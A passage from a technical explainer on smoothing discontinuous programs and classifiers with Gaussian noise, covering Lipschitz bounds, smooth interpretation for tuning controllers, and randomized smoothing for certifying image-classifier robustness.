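For the step function, this average is the probability that x + ε is positive. With σ = 0.5, it is 50% at x = 0, 84% at x = 0.5 and 98% at x = 1. The jump has become an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is 0.80.

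One method smooths control programs to search for good settings, and another smooths image classifiers to prove that a label cannot change.

### Why noise limits the slope

Suppose the outputs of f lie between 0 and 1. The function may have any number of inputs and jumps. By Stein's lemma, which *GREAT Score* (2023) uses for classifiers, the smoothed function has a gradient everywhere:

∇f̂(x) = average of ε f(x + ε), divided by σ².

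To get the slope in one direction, we replace ε by its component s in that direction. However many inputs there are, s is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The average of s · f(x + ε) is largest if f returns 1 wherever s is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. It then equals σ/√(2π), so the slope is at most

1 / (σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ.

The worst case is therefore a step function, and no smaller constant would work. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the bound this way for σ = 1. If the outputs span a range r, the constant is r times as large. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adds that averaging never increases a function's Lipschitz constant, and that an earlier published bound was twice as large as necessary.

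The outputs must be bounded. Averaging x² gives x² + σ², which still has no global Lipschitz constant.

### Tuning a gearbox

The first method is smooth interpretation. *Smooth Interpretation* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2010) applies it to a model of a car with five gears. The controller needs four speeds at which to shift up, and each shift leaves the gearbox disengaged for 0.8 seconds. A program simulates 20 seconds of driving in 0.1-second steps and returns an error, which is small if the car reaches its target speed quickly. The task is to find the four speeds that minimize the error.

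The error has jumps and large plateaus, where small changes to the speeds don't affect it. A search that compares nearby settings gets stuck on a plateau because they all give the same error. Smoothing helps because the average at a point on the plateau includes some of the lower errors beyond its edge, and their share grows as the search moves towards them.

No algorithm can compute this average exactly for every program, so smooth interpretation approximates it. It runs the program on a weighted list of Gaussians instead of a single input:

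1. It starts with one Gaussian centred on the input.
2. At an assignment, it applies the formula to the mean of each Gaussian and leaves the spread unchanged.
3. At a guard, it computes the probability that each Gaussian satisfies the condition. It sends a copy down each path, with the weight divided accordingly.
4. Where paths meet again, it joins their lists. If the list is too long, it repeatedly merges the two Gaussians whose merger loses the least information.
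5. It stops repeating a loop when the weight still inside falls below 10⁻⁸.

The result is the weighted average of the final means. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama work through the program "if x > 0 then x else 0", which computes ReLU, for an input of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The guard is true with probability 0.69, so the final list has one Gaussian with mean 0.5 and weight 0.69, and another with mean 0 and weight 0.31. The result is 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.345.

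The exact average is 0.698, about twice as much. The error arises at the guard, where the method reweights each Gaussian but doesn't cut off the part that fails the condition. Only positive values take the first path, and their mean is about 1.01, but the method uses 0.5. For an input of −1, the method returns −0.16, although the program never returns a negative number.

Merging can do more damage: two equally likely paths in gears 2 and 4 would become one path in gear 3. The simulation has on the order of 2²⁰⁰ paths (about 10⁶⁰), but the experiment kept at most 80 Gaussians. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama found that the smoothed error became meaningless unless the method precisely tracked the next gear and the time left in each shift.

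They searched with the Nelder–Mead method, which moves a small cluster of trial points towards lower values and doesn't need gradients. The correct shift speeds were 14, 24, 40 and 65. When all four started at 50 or at 40, the unsmoothed search stayed on a plateau, while the smoothed search quickly found a good solution. When they started at 30, the unsmoothed search did better, because smoothing also moves the point where the error is lowest. The full algorithm therefore starts with a lot of noise and reduces it in stages.

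In the second, harder experiment, a PID controller, a common kind of feedback controller, had to turn a wheel with a brake to an angle of π radians at a set time. The search had to choose 11 parameters. The error was 0 if the wheel ended within 0.00001 radians of the target and 10 otherwise, so it was flat across nearly the whole search space. After 90 steps without smoothing, the best controller let the wheel drift with the brake constantly on. With smoothing at a standard deviation of 0.01, the search found a controller that turned the wheel smoothly from 2 radians and braked near the end to stop it at the target.

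### Jumps that return, and a version with guarantees

The approximation can bring back the jumps that averaging removes. A small change in the input may change which Gaussians the method merges, which changes the result abruptly. In the wheel experiment, a limit of 30 Gaussians caused large jumps in part of the search space, and raising the limit to 150 almost eliminated them.

*Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) examines this problem while adapting the method to gradient descent. Ordinary automatic differentiation follows one path and ignores the jumps between paths. In the program "if x > 0 then 3 + x else 1 − x", used earlier as an example of expert routing, noise makes the two paths equally likely at x = 0, and their slopes, 1 and −1, average to zero. But increasing x makes the path with the larger output more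 likely. With σ = 1, the smoothed function therefore has a slope of about 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, where 2 is the size of the jump and 0.4 is the approximate density of the noise at zero.

Smooth interpretation can capture this effect because the weights of its Gaussians depend on x. However, Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger found that with few Gaussians the computed slope could jump or even have the wrong sign. They tried to correct the other approximations, such as not cutting the Gaussians at guards, but the errors from merging were much larger. They then developed an alternative that runs the program on random inputs and estimates both the slope along each path and the effect of switching paths. It was competitive on all four test problems and by far the fastest to converge on the one with the most parameters. *DeGAS* (2026) continues the approach without sampling, for programs that themselves make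 random choices.

In a follow-up, *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* (2011), Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama describe a method that computes an interval guaranteed to contain the exact average. The method bounds the program above and below by two simpler programs, which use linear formulas on boxes of inputs and whose averages can be calculated exactly with a formula. If one function never exceeds another, its average never exceeds the other's, so the original program's average must lie between those two averages.

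Both ends of the interval are smooth functions. If the noise stays above a fixed level, their slopes grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. This is weaker than a Lipschitz bound, since x² satisfies it without being Lipschitz. However, the programs may have unbounded outputs, and no bound on the slope would hold for all of them. The interval can also be wide if the simpler programs fit the original poorly.

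### The certified radius of a smoothed classifier

The second method is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the image.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image "cat". The probability of "cat" changes at a rate of at most 0.80, and "cat" remains the most common label as long as its probability is above 50%. Applying the Lipschitz bound directly therefore gives a certified radius of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.80 = 0.50.

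Cohen and colleagues obtain a larger radius by finding the worst-case base classifier. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" 90% of the time at this image, it is the one whose probability of "cat" falls the most when the image moves by δ. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows that this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with "cat" on the near side and another label on the far side.

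Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The noise along δ must stay on the near side of the boundary 90% of the time, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(0.9) from the image. Once the image has moved a distance ‖δ‖ towards it, the probability of "cat" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is 61% after a move of 0.5 and reaches 50% when the image is on the boundary. The certified radius is therefore

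R = σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

If the most common label has probability p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, the general formula is

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The bound improves from 0.50 to 0.64 because a smoothed function can be steep only where its average is near 50%. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states the exact limit on the slope for σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, the slope is at most 0.35 where the average is 90%. As Brau and colleagues explain, this is still a Lipschitz argument. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probabilities gives scores with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, and dividing their margin by 2/σ gives the formula for R.

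The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may be a transformer, a routed model or an ordinary program full of branches. It uses only the probabilities, so we don't need to see the classifier's weights or code. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed if these probabilities are all we know.

Randomized smoothing uses noise to hide the effect of a small change to an image, much as a private database query uses noise to hide the effect of one person's row. Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from differential privacy to give the first guarantee of this kind for images, but their radius was much smaller. The main difference from a private query is that randomized smoothing adds noise to the input, so it doesn't need the sensitivity bound that a query needs when noise is added to its output.

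### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. They run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label.
2. They run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From this count, they compute a lower bound on the label's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
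4. If the bound is above 50%, they return the label and a radius. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "cat", the lower bound is about 89.7% and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. The certificate holds only with high probability, because there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the sample was misleading. A test on 500 images would therefore produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average.

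The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is only 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Adding samples raises this limit very slowly, because Φ⁻¹ increases only slightly each time the gap between the probability and 1 is halved.

A prediction without a certificate takes far fewer runs. With 100 copies, each prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can make abstaining more likely, even within the certified radius, by moving the image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The smoothed classifier's true answer doesn't change there, but a limited number of copies may not be enough to determine it.

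### Results on ImageNet in 2019

A network trained on clean photographs usually does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier, a ResNet-50, on images with added noise. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. They trained several versions and reported the best for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
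| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

At radius 2, the best certified accuracy was 19%. The paper lists a noise level of 0.5 for this result, but 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.9 at that level, so the 0.5 is probably a misprint for 1.

At the time, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Its 37% at radius 1 is also higher than the 22.4% of the largest LipNeXt model from 2026, although the tests differ and LipNeXt's certificates don't depend on sampling. Smoothing needs about 100,000 runs of the network per image, compared with one for LipNeXt. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds in 2019, so the 500 test photographs took about 15 hours, and all 50,000 in the standard ImageNet validation set would have taken two months. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues still name the amount of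 computing and the probabilistic guarantee as the main obstacles to using the method.

### Small changes to every pixel

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, while the certified radius in the example is 0.64. The method works because only the component of the noise along the attacker's change matters, and that component has a typical size of 0.5.

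The certificate is much less useful if the attacker may change every colour value a little. Changing each of d values by t produces a change of Euclidean length t√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees a radius of only R/√d in the maximum norm. For R = 0.64 and this photograph, that radius is 0.0017, or 0.4 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

For Gaussian noise, a better proof could not fix this without using more information about the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that for any change longer than R, there is a base classifier that has the same probabilities at the original image but whose smoothed label is altered by the change. A proof that uses only the probabilities can therefore certify exactly the changes in a Euclidean ball of radius R, and the largest maximum-norm ball that fits inside it has radius R/√d.

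Certifying changes of 8 levels in every colour value would require a Euclidean radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, we would have to increase the noise to a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Higher resolution does not necessarily make matters worse, however. If we double a picture's width and height by replacing each pixel with four copies, averaging the copies halves the noise, so a classifier can tolerate twice as much noise as before. R and √d both double, so R/√d stays the same. Cohen and colleagues use a similar argument to show that larger images can have larger Euclidean radii.

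### Searching and proving need different averages

Smooth interpretation uses the average to guide a search. The algorithm then runs the original program on the setting it found and keeps that setting only if it beats the best one so far. A poor approximation of the average can waste time or miss a good solution, but it can't improve a bad setting's score in this comparison. In randomized smoothing, the average is part of the proof, so an estimate that is too high can produce a false certificate.

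This difference also affects whether sampling is good enough. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama rejected sampling in 2010 because they knew of no way to guarantee that the samples would cover the executions that matter most. If one noisy setting in a million succeeds in the wheel example, a run of 100,000 samples would miss every success about 90% of the time, and the estimated error would stay flat at 10. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger's sampling method later succeeded, so this objection does not hold for every search problem.

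We can certify a label without finding rare executions. If all 100,000 sampled noisy copies get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence the other labels have a combined probability of at most 0.00007, so the base classifier's behavior on unsampled copies can't change the vote.

The same reasoning works for programs that return numbers in a known range, and *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the formula. Suppose a program's outputs lie between 0 and 10, and its average output is 9 under noise with σ = 0.5. If the input moves by at most 0.5, the average stays above 6.1, however many branches the program has. We can therefore prove a Lipschitz property for a program by sampling, without analyzing its code.

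### When the averaged program is acceptable

The guarantee applies only to the averaged function. This is rarely a problem for an image classifier, because its users want a good label and don't care whether it comes from one run or from a vote. But they do have to use the vote, because the certificate doesn't cover the base classifier, which may still change its answer after a tiny change to the image.

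For some programs, the average output is the correct one. A graphics program that draws a fine pattern computes the colour at a point, but a pixel covers an area and should show the average colour over that area. *Approximate Program Smoothing Using Mean-Variance Statistics, with Application to Procedural Shader Bandlimiting* (2017) describes a compiler that smooths such programs automatically.

For others, the average is meaningless. In the earlier knapsack example, the budget is 5 and the only item costs 5 and is worth 100. If we add noise with σ = 0.1 to the cost, the average value is 50 at a cost of 5, 84 at 4.9 and 16 at 5.1. The averaged function has a Lipschitz constant of about 400, but no purchase is worth 50. A soft mixture of experts also blends the outputs of different branches, but its experts are trained to work with such blends.

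A vote avoids this problem because it returns an output that the program produced. It also leaves a program with a single threshold unchanged. If the program tests whether x is greater than 40, more than half of the noisy inputs are above 40 exactly when x is, and the certified radius is the exact distance from x to 40. With several conditions, however, the vote can differ from the original program. Suppose a program rejects every x between 39.9 and 40.1 and accepts all others. With σ = 0.5, only 16% of the noisy copies of x = 40 fall in the rejected range, so the vote accepts it. If the narrow range is a legal or safety requirement, the smoothed program is wrong to accept x = 40.

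Smoothing can also hide the faults that verification is meant to find. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama give the example "if x = 0 then 1 else 0", whose average is 0 everywhere because the noisy input equals 0 with probability zero. A program that fails at a single input therefore has the same average as a correct one. Even if it fails throughout a range of width 0.000001, the average with σ = 0.5 changes by less than one millionth, provided the outputs lie between 0 and 1. Parnas worried about such hidden surprises, and certifying the average does not remove them from the original program.

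A verifier that has to prove something about the original program can use smoothing only for the search, and must check the result another way. In *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search*, Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama look for numerical parameters that make a program satisfy its assertions and score well on a numerical goal, given a probability distribution for its inputs. The assertions are conditions on the original program, so averaging over noise can't prove that it satisfies them.
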